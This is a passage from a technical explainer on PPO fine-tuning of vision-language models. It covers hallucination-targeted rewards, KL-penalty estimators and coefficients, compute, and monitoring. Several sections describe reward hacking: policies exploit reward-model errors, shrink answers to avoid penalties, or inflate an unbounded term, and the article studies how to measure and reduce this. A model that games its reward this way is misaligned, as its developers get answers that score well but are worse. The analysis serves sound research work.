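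In principle, the value model can locate an error within an answer. Suppose the answer is "A motorcycle stands by the road, ridden by a man in a red helmet", and the error begins at "ridden". The value model predicts 1.0 up to the comma and 0.2 from "ridden" onward, and the final score is 0.2. Ignoring the KL penalty and the discount, $\lambda = 0$ gives "ridden" an advantage of −0.8 and every other token zero. With $\lambda = 1$, "ridden" and all the correct tokens before it receive −0.8. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a correct token ten positions before the error still receives about −0.48. LLaVA-RLHF uses $\lambda = 1$, so an error lowers the advantage of every token before it.

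A lower $\lambda$ helps only if the value model's prediction drops at the right word. *TPPO* (2026) reports that, in text reasoning with checkable answers, standard value models in PPO fail to track how the expected reward changes from token to token. The task looks harder with images, since the value model must also detect that nobody is on the motorcycle. A value model initialized from the reward model also inherits whatever the reward model misses.

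### Rewards for sentences, claims and tokens

A more direct remedy is to reward or penalize the policy at the point where the error occurs. Gunjal and colleagues showed how a visual reward model can supply these rewards and penalties. They placed each label on the last token of a sentence or part of a sentence, so the model can score every segment of a description in a single forward pass.

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) uses segment-level scores in PPO. ChatGPT split each segment, a part of a sentence, into simple facts such as "there is a couch" and "the couch is red", and LLaVA 1.5 checked each fact against the image. These AI-generated labels, not human feedback, were used to train three reward models: one for invented objects, one for wrong attributes and one for wrong relations between objects. During PPO, each reward model could penalize the policy at the end of each segment.

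They used the same policy architecture as the smaller LLaVA-RLHF and tested on MMHal-Bench, where a higher score is better.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Share of answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 0.67 |
| One reward model, one score per answer | 2.41 | 0.60 |
| Three reward models, scores per segment | 3.09 | 0.36 |
| The same without the object reward model | 2.31 | 0.56 |

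Segment rewards did much better than the single score on MMHal-Bench, but the benchmark is small, and the better system also used three specialised reward models instead of one. Without the object model, segment rewards did about as well as the single score. So the gain can't come only from placing the reward nearer the error. A reward model that reliably detects invented objects appears to matter at least as much.

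*Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) assigns rewards to individual tokens without using labels. A text-to-image model draws a picture from the policy's caption. If the caption mentions a tennis racket, the picture will contain one, and a detector looks for the racket in the original photograph. If it isn't there, the tokens for "tennis racket" receive a penalty of −1. Attributes and positions that differ between the two pictures incur smaller penalties. The last token also receives a reward for the overall similarity of the two pictures.

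GPT-4V counted 2.42 hallucinations per InstructBLIP caption before training, 2.26 after PPO with the overall reward alone, and 1.49 after PPO with the token penalties added. Both PPO runs used the overall reward, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalties better than Jing and Du's does, though it covers only 200 images. With the penalties alone, the policy learned to write as little as possible, because an empty caption has no errors to penalise.

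The automatic scorer gave the larger penalty to the false caption in only 78% of test pairs, and mPLUG-Owl2 improved only from 2.51 hallucinations to 2.32. The paper claims that captions also came to cover more of the objects in the image, but in its results coverage fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for LLaVA and from 0.36 to 0.34 for InstructBLIP. The method works only for captions, because a picture can't be redrawn from the answer to a narrow question.

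To counter the bias towards short answers, Li, Guo and colleagues balance the positive and negative advantages within each answer. Each hallucinated token receives an advantage of −1, and the correct factual tokens share a positive total of the same size. With three wrong tokens and 60 correct ones, each correct token receives 3/60 = 0.05, so the advantages sum to zero. Saying less then brings no gain, and neither does padding an answer with safe facts, because an answer without errors receives no signal. This method gave the most faithful answers for both models tested on all three text benchmarks. The result may not hold for images, where checking a claim is harder than looking it up in a document.

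Several methods from 2026 use the image to divide up the credit. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) points out that only some tokens depend strongly on the image, while many training methods give all tokens the same signal. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measures this dependence by comparing the model's next-token predictions with and without the image. *ASTERISM* (2026), which needs no value model, covers questions about several images and compares each token's probability given all the images with its probability given the best single one.

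*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more of the credit for a good answer to tokens that depend on both the image and the question, but spreads the blame for a bad answer evenly across all its tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues do the opposite with blame. Spreading it evenly is safer when nobody has located the error, because a token can depend on the image and still be wrong. For example, a model that misreads a blue helmet as red may rely heavily on the image for the word "red".

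### Settings in two published systems

| Setting | LLaVA-RLHF | IXC-2.5-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 7 or 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Trained weights | LoRA, rank 64 | – |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 256 |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵, cosine decay | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Number of iterations | About 500 | – |
| Discount γ | 1 | 0.99 |
| GAE λ | 1 | 0.95 |
| Clipping range ε | – | 0.2 |
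| KL coefficient β | 0.1, constant | – |
| Value model starts from | Reward model | Reward model |

A dash marks a setting the paper does not state. Sun and colleagues describe their batch of 512 as two epochs of gradient steps with 256 answers each, which leaves some doubt about how many answers they collected per iteration. The rest of their account supports 512. They went through about 72,000 questions four times, which makes about 288,000 answers, or 560 batches of 512. They cap the length of the gradient at 1 so that one odd batch can't change the weights too much.

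These numbers do not transfer well between systems. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and about three times that for the value model, and did not mention LoRA. LoRA usually tolerates higher rates because it trains few weights, and Sun and colleagues, who used it, set a rate 60 times Zheng and colleagues' policy rate. But Jing and Du used LoRA on the same policy architecture as Sun and colleagues, with a rate of only 10⁻⁷. The right rate depends on the scale of the rewards, the batch size and the number of updates per batch, so a published rate is only a starting point for a short trial run.

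### Memory and compute

PPO keeps four networks in memory. The smaller LLaVA-RLHF uses two networks of 7 billion parameters and two of 13 billion, for a total of 40 billion. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 80 GB, which fills the largest version of the A100, a common training GPU, before training starts.

Training every weight of the policy and the value model would take far more memory. A common setup with the Adam optimiser needs another 14 bytes per trained parameter: two for the gradient, eight for two running averages and four for a more precise copy of the weight. For 20 billion trained parameters, that adds 280 GB.

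LoRA removes most of this memory use. Rank-64 matrices on all the attention and feed-forward layers add about 160 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and 250 million to a 13-billion-parameter one. Training both sets takes about 7 GB of memory, including the optimiser.

LoRA also lets networks share their frozen weights. The reference model is the policy with the added matrices switched off, so one 7-billion-parameter base can serve both. The reward model and the value model can share a 13-billion-parameter base, each with its own added matrices.

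| | Weights | Gradients, optimiser and added matrices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 80 GB | 280 GB | 360 GB |
| LoRA, four separate networks | 80 GB | 7 GB | 87 GB |
| LoRA, two shared bases | 40 GB | 7 GB | 47 GB |

Even with LoRA, all four networks fit on one 80 GB GPU only if they share base models or use fewer than two bytes per weight. The larger LLaVA-RLHF can need less memory for weights than the smaller one. Its policy and reward model start from the same 13-billion-parameter model, so all four networks could share one 26 GB copy.

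The totals leave out the memory for processing text and images, which is much larger for vision-language models than for text models. The policy stores intermediate results for every token so far, including the image tokens, to avoid recomputing them as it generates an answer. In a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, this takes about 0.8 MB per token. The 576 vectors of one image take nearly 0.5 GB, and generating 32 answers in parallel takes 15 GB for the images alone.

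Images also add computing time. With a 50-token question and a 100-token answer, the image makes up about four-fifths of the input, and all four networks process it. If the image encoder is frozen, developers can run it once per image and reuse the vectors, but the language models must still process them. Generating the answer is usually the slowest part because the model produces its tokens one at a time.

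Finer rewards take even more compute. Jing and Du used three reward models with 13 billion parameters each, and four 80 GB GPUs. Kim and colleagues generate four images for every caption, because a single image may leave out an object by chance.

### Signals to log and what failure looks like

The reward and the training loss, which developers look at first, can look healthy while the policy gets worse. Zheng and colleagues saw this in a run of basic PPO on a text model. The loss settled and the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well. Growing KL divergence from the reference model, longer answers, and falling perplexity did reveal the problem. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, so a low value means the model produces nearly the same text every time.

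| Signal | What failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | Flat from the start | Learning rate too low, or the sampled answers score too much alike |
| KL from the reference model | A sudden or accelerating rise | The policy is moving away from answers the reward model can judge |
| Answer length | Steady growth, or collapse to a few words | The reward favours length, or penalties make silence the safest answer |
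| Perplexity | A steep fall | The policy is repeating a few patterns |
| KL from the old policy | Large jumps within one batch | Learning rate too high, or too many passes over the batch |
| Share of clipped tokens | Large and growing | The same |
| Value loss | Stays high or suddenly jumps | The value model can't keep up, so the advantages are mostly noise |
| Effect of removing the image | Shrinks during training | The policy is relying more on wording and less on the picture |

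The last row is specific to vision-language models. Other work assigns credit by comparing results with and without the image. Developers could also use this comparison as a warning sign by running it on the same few hundred questions throughout training. This use is untested, and a fall in the difference between the two results would be a reason to read the answers but wouldn't prove a fault.

If each answer enters only one gradient step, a near-zero share of clipped tokens can be normal, because most ratios stay close to one and clipping rarely applies. The KL from the old policy in the textbook's code is separate from the KL penalty, even though both often appear in logs as "KL".

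Zheng and colleagues found that a KL penalty on each token kept PPO training stable for longer than limiting the rewards did. To limit the rewards, they rescaled them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then clipped them at a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.3, the run looked stable for a while, but the same trends as in an unstable run appeared more slowly, so they expect it to collapse eventually. An extra reward for varied output worked only with carefully chosen settings.

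Their final recipe combines rescaled and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a value model trained in advance, limits on the gradient and on the value update, and some ordinary pre-training text mixed into each update to protect the model's general language ability. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The experiments used text models of 7 billion parameters, and the team tuned the recipe more for stability than for answer quality. Training a vision-language model therefore still requires saving the policy at regular intervals and having people compare its answers with the starting model's on a fixed set of images.

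## Setting the KL penalty

The policy keeps the reference model's mistakes if the coefficient β is too high and learns the reward model's mistakes if β is too low. Published values range from 0.1 in LLaVA-RLHF to thousands of times smaller.

### What the penalty measures

For one image and question, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid I,x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

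The sum runs over all possible answers, and training averages the result over images and questions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so PPO's per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.2 to answer A (nobody is riding the motorcycle), 0.799 to B (the rider is a man) and 0.001 to C (the long paragraph about a woman in a red helmet). A policy that always gives B has a divergence of log(1/0.799) = 0.22. The divergence is 1.61 for a policy that always gives A and 6.91 for one that always gives C. The policy can therefore stop giving a common answer with only a small penalty, but the penalty for adopting a rare one is large. With the order reversed, all three divergences would be infinite, because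 each policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference model sometimes gives.

### The best policy for a given coefficient

For one image and question, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is short for $\pi(y \mid I,x)$. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

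The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *VLAW* (2026) uses the same solution for robot policies, with the advantage in place of the reward, and weights the robot's recorded actions by the exponential factor for imitation learning.

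In the motorcycle example, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. Suppose it wrongly scores C at 2.5. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

| β | A (correct) | B (false) | C (false, fluent) | Average reward score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.786 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
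| 0.3 | 0.603 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | less than 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 2.50 | 6.90 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how both extremes fail. At β = 10 the policy still usually invents a male rider, and at β = 0.1 it almost always invents a woman in a red helmet. The average reward score rises as β falls, so a developer who chose β by the score would choose the worst policy.

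Lowering β makes an answer more probable only while that answer scores above the policy's average. The probability of the correct answer, A, peaks at about 0.62 near β = 0.34, where the average reaches A's score of 1.2. Lowering β further shifts probability from A to C. No value of β does better, because the penalty does not correct the reward model's score for C. A more accurate reward model allows a weaker penalty. If it had given C a score of 0.9, for example, A's probability would have been 0.998 at β = 0.1.

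Training multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. Answer C starts out 200 times less likely than answer A but scores 1.3 points higher, so it becomes more likely than A once β falls below 1.3/log 200, or about 0.25.

A real run may stop long before it reaches this optimum, because the policy can learn from C's high score only after it has produced C. LLaVA-RLHF's training went through its questions four times, and four samples would include an answer with a probability of 0.001 only about 0.4% of the time. This gives limited protection, because the policy also learns from other questions. If vivid invented details score well on many photographs, answers like C become more common everywhere.

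The actual LLaVA-RLHF, trained with β = 0.1, gave neither B nor C. Sun and colleagues report that its answer was that the image did not provide enough information and showed only a parked motorcycle, but that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary. The answer also included a warning against judging gender from appearance. It is more accurate than B, but much longer and less clear than "nobody is riding it".

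### How the penalty differs from clipping

Clipping limits policy changes only within one batch, so small changes can add up across batches. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.001 and rises by 20% with each batch reaches 0.85 after 37 batches, even though every update stays within the range.

The KL penalty grows with the policy's total drift from the reference model, but it sets no hard limit. A high enough score from the reward model outweighs any finite penalty, and a single badly scaled update can move the policy a long way before the penalty has any effect. PPO therefore uses both clipping and the KL penalty.

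The equations that Zang and colleagues give for IXC-2.5-Chat blur this distinction by putting the reference model in the clipping ratio. They contain no separate KL term, so clipping would be the only restraint on total drift. Their β of 0.95 is the advantage-estimation setting λ, not a KL coefficient.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

A policy can write far too many different answers for anyone to calculate the sum over all of them, so training estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The three usual estimators are

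$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first estimator is the log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, but its individual values vary a lot because they are negative whenever the policy makes a token less likely than the reference model does. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) explains why half the squared log-ratio is a good estimator despite its bias, and how $k_3$ removes the bias while keeping the variance low. The extra term in $k_3$, $u - 1$, averages zero over the policy's own samples and tends to offset the variation in the log-ratio.

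The best policy for β = 1 in the motorcycle example shows the difference. Its true divergence is 0.073, with each whole answer counted as one sample.

| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.007 | – | – |
| $k_1$ | 0.58 | −0.22 | 1.88 | 0.073 | 0.41 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.76 | 0.086 | 0.15 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.073 | 0.09 |

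In this case, $k_1$ needs about 19 times as many samples as $k_3$ for the same precision. The bias of $k_2$ is small here but grows as the policy drifts. For the best policy at β = 0.3, $k_2$ averages 3.97, while the true divergence is 1.65.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the variance in another way. At each position, its estimator averages over every token the policy could have picked, not just the one it did. The model already calculates the probabilities of all these tokens, but storing them takes memory. *Not All Tokens See Equally* describes the full calculation as practically prohibitive for vision-language models with vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, and instead uses a low-variance, non-negative estimate from the sampled tokens.

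All these properties assume that the tokens are sampled from the policy whose divergence the developer wants to know. According to PyTorch's TorchRL documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of $k_3$ on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. This matters in PPO because, after the first gradient step on a batch, the answers come from the old policy rather than the current one.

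### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. To reduce the divergence, training needs its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, which is

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. The log-ratio is then treated as a constant that lowers the reward for the sampled tokens, and with $k_1$ the gradient has exactly this form. GRPO popularized adding the estimate to the training loss instead and differentiating it directly.

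Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise to the gradient but, on average, does not pull the policy back towards the reference model. The reference model's probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so differentiating $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ leaves only $\nabla \log \pi$. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's samples because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found such mistakes in several open-source projects and papers. They also found code that produces only part of the gradient because it treats each token separately, ignoring how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. For example, if the policy begins "The woman on the motorcycle", it is likely to continue with text that the reference model rarely generates, and the gradient for those first words should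 account for that later divergence.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both placements on the text models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on math problems with β from 0.05 to 1 and used a program to check the answers.

| Estimator | Position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Biased, zero on average | Often unstable |
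| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

A plausible explanation for the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward is that it penalizes tokens the policy already uses too little. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.3. Then $k_1$ is −1.10, so subtracting it gives the token a bonus that helps to restore its probability. But $k_3$ is 3 − 1 − 1.10 = 0.90, so subtracting it discourages the token further.

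With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient matches that of the reversed KL divergence for each token. This also pulls the policy towards the reference model, so training stays stable even though it optimizes a slightly different objective. Putting $k_1$ in the reward still produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores were a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions unlike the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

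*A Comedy of Estimators* gives good reason to keep the usual PPO arrangement, though it doesn't cover images or PPO's value model. Its other main result, that a smaller β generally improved accuracy, transfers less well because the rewards in those runs came from a program that checked the answers. With a learned visual reward model, a weaker penalty also gives the policy more freedom to exploit wrong scores.

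Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the answers come from a policy several updates old. In this setting, no arrangement gives an unbiased gradient. But using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilized training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty, and $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final model.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) covers $k_2$, which Shah and colleagues left out. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the log-ratio times $\nabla \log \pi$, which is the correct gradient for a single token. The paper also describes a combined estimator that takes its value from $k_3$ and its gradient from $k_2$. This gradient leaves out a token's effect on later tokens when it is applied to each token separately. It also becomes biased when the samples come from an old policy, though generally less so than the gradients of $k_1$ and $k_3$.

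### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Sun and colleagues kept β constant, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. A constant β fixes how much extra reward offsets a given increase in KL divergence, but the policy still moves further when the reward model's scores are widely spread than when they are similar for every answer.

An adaptive coefficient sets a target for the divergence instead. In OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning GPT-2, the training code adjusted β after each batch:

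$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 batches. This slow adjustment keeps one unusual batch from changing the penalty much, but it also delays the response to a sudden jump in divergence.

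An adaptive coefficient makes runs with different reward models easier to compare, because each ends at a similar distance from the reference model. But developers still have to choose a target divergence that suits the answer length. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 0.4 nats over a 20-token answer and 5.5 over the 274 tokens of an average IXC-2.5-Chat answer. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, β rises to hold the divergence at its target, so the logged divergence stays steady while the answers get worse. Logging β as well makes this problem easier to detect.

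Another option is to replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy at regular intervals. According to Shah and colleagues, this can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. The penalty then limits only the drift since the last replacement, which suits rewards that a program can check. If a reward model overrates some false answers, however, replacing the reference model would remove the fixed reference that limits the policy's drift toward them.

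### Why published coefficients differ so much

Published values of the KL coefficient span four orders of magnitude. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. Anthropic used 0.001 for a text assistant in 2022, and its researchers thought even this small penalty might be unnecessary. ByteDance's vision-language model Seed1.5-VL (2025) used 0.00001 for general prompts, to limit exploitation of the reward model, and zero for prompts whose answers a program could check.

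These numbers mean little without the scale of the reward, because the best policy depends only on $r/\beta$. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. In the motorcycle example, scores of 12, 4 and 25 with β = 1 would produce the same policy as the original scores with β = 0.1, and that policy almost always gives answer C.

Values of β are easier to compare as 1/β. This is the KL divergence, summed over the answer, at which the penalty cancels a one-point gain in reward.

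| System | β | Scale of the reward | Divergence that cancels one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 0.1 | Preference score plus rule-based terms | 10 nats |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Preference score | 50 nats |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 0.001 | Preference score | 1,000 nats |
| Seed1.5-VL, general prompts | 0.00001 | Between 0 and 1 | 100,000 nats |

For a score trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a one-point difference corresponds to a predicted preference of 73% for the higher-scoring response, so the first three rows are roughly comparable. In Anthropic's runs the divergence was typically below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%, which explains the doubts about whether the penalty was needed. For Seed1.5-VL, the whole range of the reward is one point, and a divergence of 100 nats lowers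 the reward by a thousandth of that range.

Even in LLaVA-RLHF, where β looks large, other parts of the reward can outweigh the penalty. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question adds 2 points, enough to offset the penalty for a divergence of 20 nats. For detailed descriptions, Sun and colleagues subtract 40 points times the answer's length divided by 896 tokens, so 100 extra tokens lower the reward by about 4.5 points, as much as a divergence of 45 nats would.

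The effect of a given β also depends on the implementation. Some code averages the penalty over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, so for a 100-token answer, β = 0.1 has the same effect as β = 0.001 with a sum. If the penalty is part of the reward, normalising the advantages rescales the penalty and the reward model's score together. Normalisation rescales only the score if the penalty is in the loss, so the balance between the two shifts whenever the spread of the scores changes.

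The most useful published evidence for choosing β therefore comes from comparing values within one system. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with different KL coefficients and had people rate the outputs. Values of 0.01 to 0.02 got the best ratings, while 0 and 2 both got poor ones. This matches the motorcycle example, but the best value for a text model in 2022 is weak evidence for the best value for a vision-language model with a different reward.

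Developers can choose a starting value for β by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred questions from the reference model and measuring the typical difference in score between two answers to the same question. If that difference is 0.8, then β = 0.16 multiplies the relative probability of the better-scoring answer by up to $e^5$, or about 150. Developers can then try short runs with β three times higher and three times lower to see which direction helps. People should judge the results by looking at the answers and the images, because the lowest β will nearly always give the highest reward score.

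### What the penalty cannot do for images

The KL penalty measures how far token probabilities move from the reference model's, regardless of what the tokens mean. Suppose a photograph shows a blue helmet, and at the word for its colour the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "red" 0.3. If training swaps the two, the policy will usually get the colour wrong, but the divergence at that word is only 0.21 nats, a penalty of 0.02 points at β = 0.1. If training instead makes the policy open 99% of its answers with "Certainly!", up from 1% in the reference model, the change is harmless, but the divergence is 4.5 nats and the penalty is 0.45 points, about 22 times as large.

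A small divergence therefore does not show that the descriptions are still accurate. The false detail adds little to the penalty because the reference model was already uncertain about it, and hallucinations tend to occur in such details. The penalty discourages an invention like answer C, which the reference model almost never gives, more effectively than a wrong colour, count or position that is nearly as probable under that model as the right one.

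The penalty also preserves the reference model's errors. Answer B is false, but it is the reference model's usual answer, so giving it adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, while switching to the correct answer, A, adds 1.61 nats. The reward for A must exceed the reward for B by enough to offset the larger penalty. If the reward model scores the two answers the same, training won't push the policy toward A.

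A strong penalty also does not reliably protect a model's other abilities. InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension. In a separate experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times their usual value, but the losses on two of these tests remained and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pre-training text into the updates did recover the scores on those two tests. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in PPO. When a vision-language model is trained on everyday photographs, the penalty does not cover changes in how it reads charts, so developers who care about charts need to include them in the training or test chart reading separately.

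Some recent methods use KL divergence to measure how much the image affects the answer. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares the policy's predictions for the full image with those for a copy in which, for example, 60% of the patches are masked. Training increases this divergence, whereas the ordinary penalty reduces the divergence from the reference model. If the policy would write "man" with the same probability whether or not the motorcycle is masked, the divergence at that word is zero, and training pushes the policy to use the image more.

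The new term has no upper limit, which allows another form of reward hacking in which the policy keeps raising the term by making its predictions for the masked image increasingly strange. The paper warns that this can make performance collapse, so it adds a second term that keeps the policy's predictions from becoming too random, whether or not the image is masked.

*CPPO* (2026) uses two altered copies of each image, one without the information needed to answer the question and one that keeps it. For tokens that depend on the image, training makes the predictions for the original similar to those for the copy that keeps the information and different from those for the other copy. In the motorcycle example, hiding the empty seat should change the answer, but changing another part of the photograph should not. The paper excludes other tokens because applying this training to every token can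 restrict the policy too much and make training unstable.

Both methods reward sensitivity to the image, but a model that is sensitive to the image can still answer incorrectly. The extra terms do not measure drift from the reference model, so they cannot replace the ordinary KL penalty. They could complement it in PPO with a visual reward model, but developers would then have two coefficients to tune and would still need people to check the answers against the images.

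## How the policy exploits the reward model and what reduces it

PPO reinforces answers that the reward model overrates just as it reinforces good ones. Over hundreds of rounds, the policy can therefore raise its score without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. The KL penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

Random errors alone would make the score too optimistic. Suppose an answer's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality is then

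$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If answer quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 2 points better on average. But answers with higher scores are still better on average. Quality falls as the score rises only if the errors are systematic. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

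A reward model that starts from the same fine-tuned vision-language model as the policy misses the same visual details, which makes it prone to an error the policy can exploit. If neither model can distinguish a red helmet from a blue one, the reward model can score only the wording of the policy's guess. If labellers tended to prefer detailed answers, "a red helmet" will then score well on any photograph with a helmet in it.

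An experiment on text models supports the idea that a shared starting point produces shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when one reward model picked the best of many answers, reward models from the same pretraining run as that one scored its choices much higher than the others did. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment compared reward models with each other, not with a policy.

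Reward model errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because training pushes the policy towards them. According to the theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can still guide training almost as well as a perfect one. Accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers is a poor measure of how well a reward model ranks the best ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before judging and do better on validation tests but often lose that advantage once a policy trains against them.

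### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires judging quality at many points in many runs, which is expensive with human labellers. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then ran PPO against each proxy without a KL penalty and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

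Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to the data, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The second formula applies to picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Under PPO, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The table uses made-up constants, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, and a proxy score that rises by 0.6 per unit of $d$. In the experiments, the proxy score also grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

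| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 7.3 | 1.21 |
| 400 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality peaked at a higher level and at a higher KL divergence. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one improved less.

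With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were barely better than chance. Adding comparisons helped, but making four passes through the same ones did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, which a developer would need to decide how many labels to buy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, so the shape of the curve is not specific to PPO. But the constants come from text models, and the gold model's labels in the original experiment had no noise, so the peak for a visual reward model could be at a very different divergence.

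### Measurements on vision-language models

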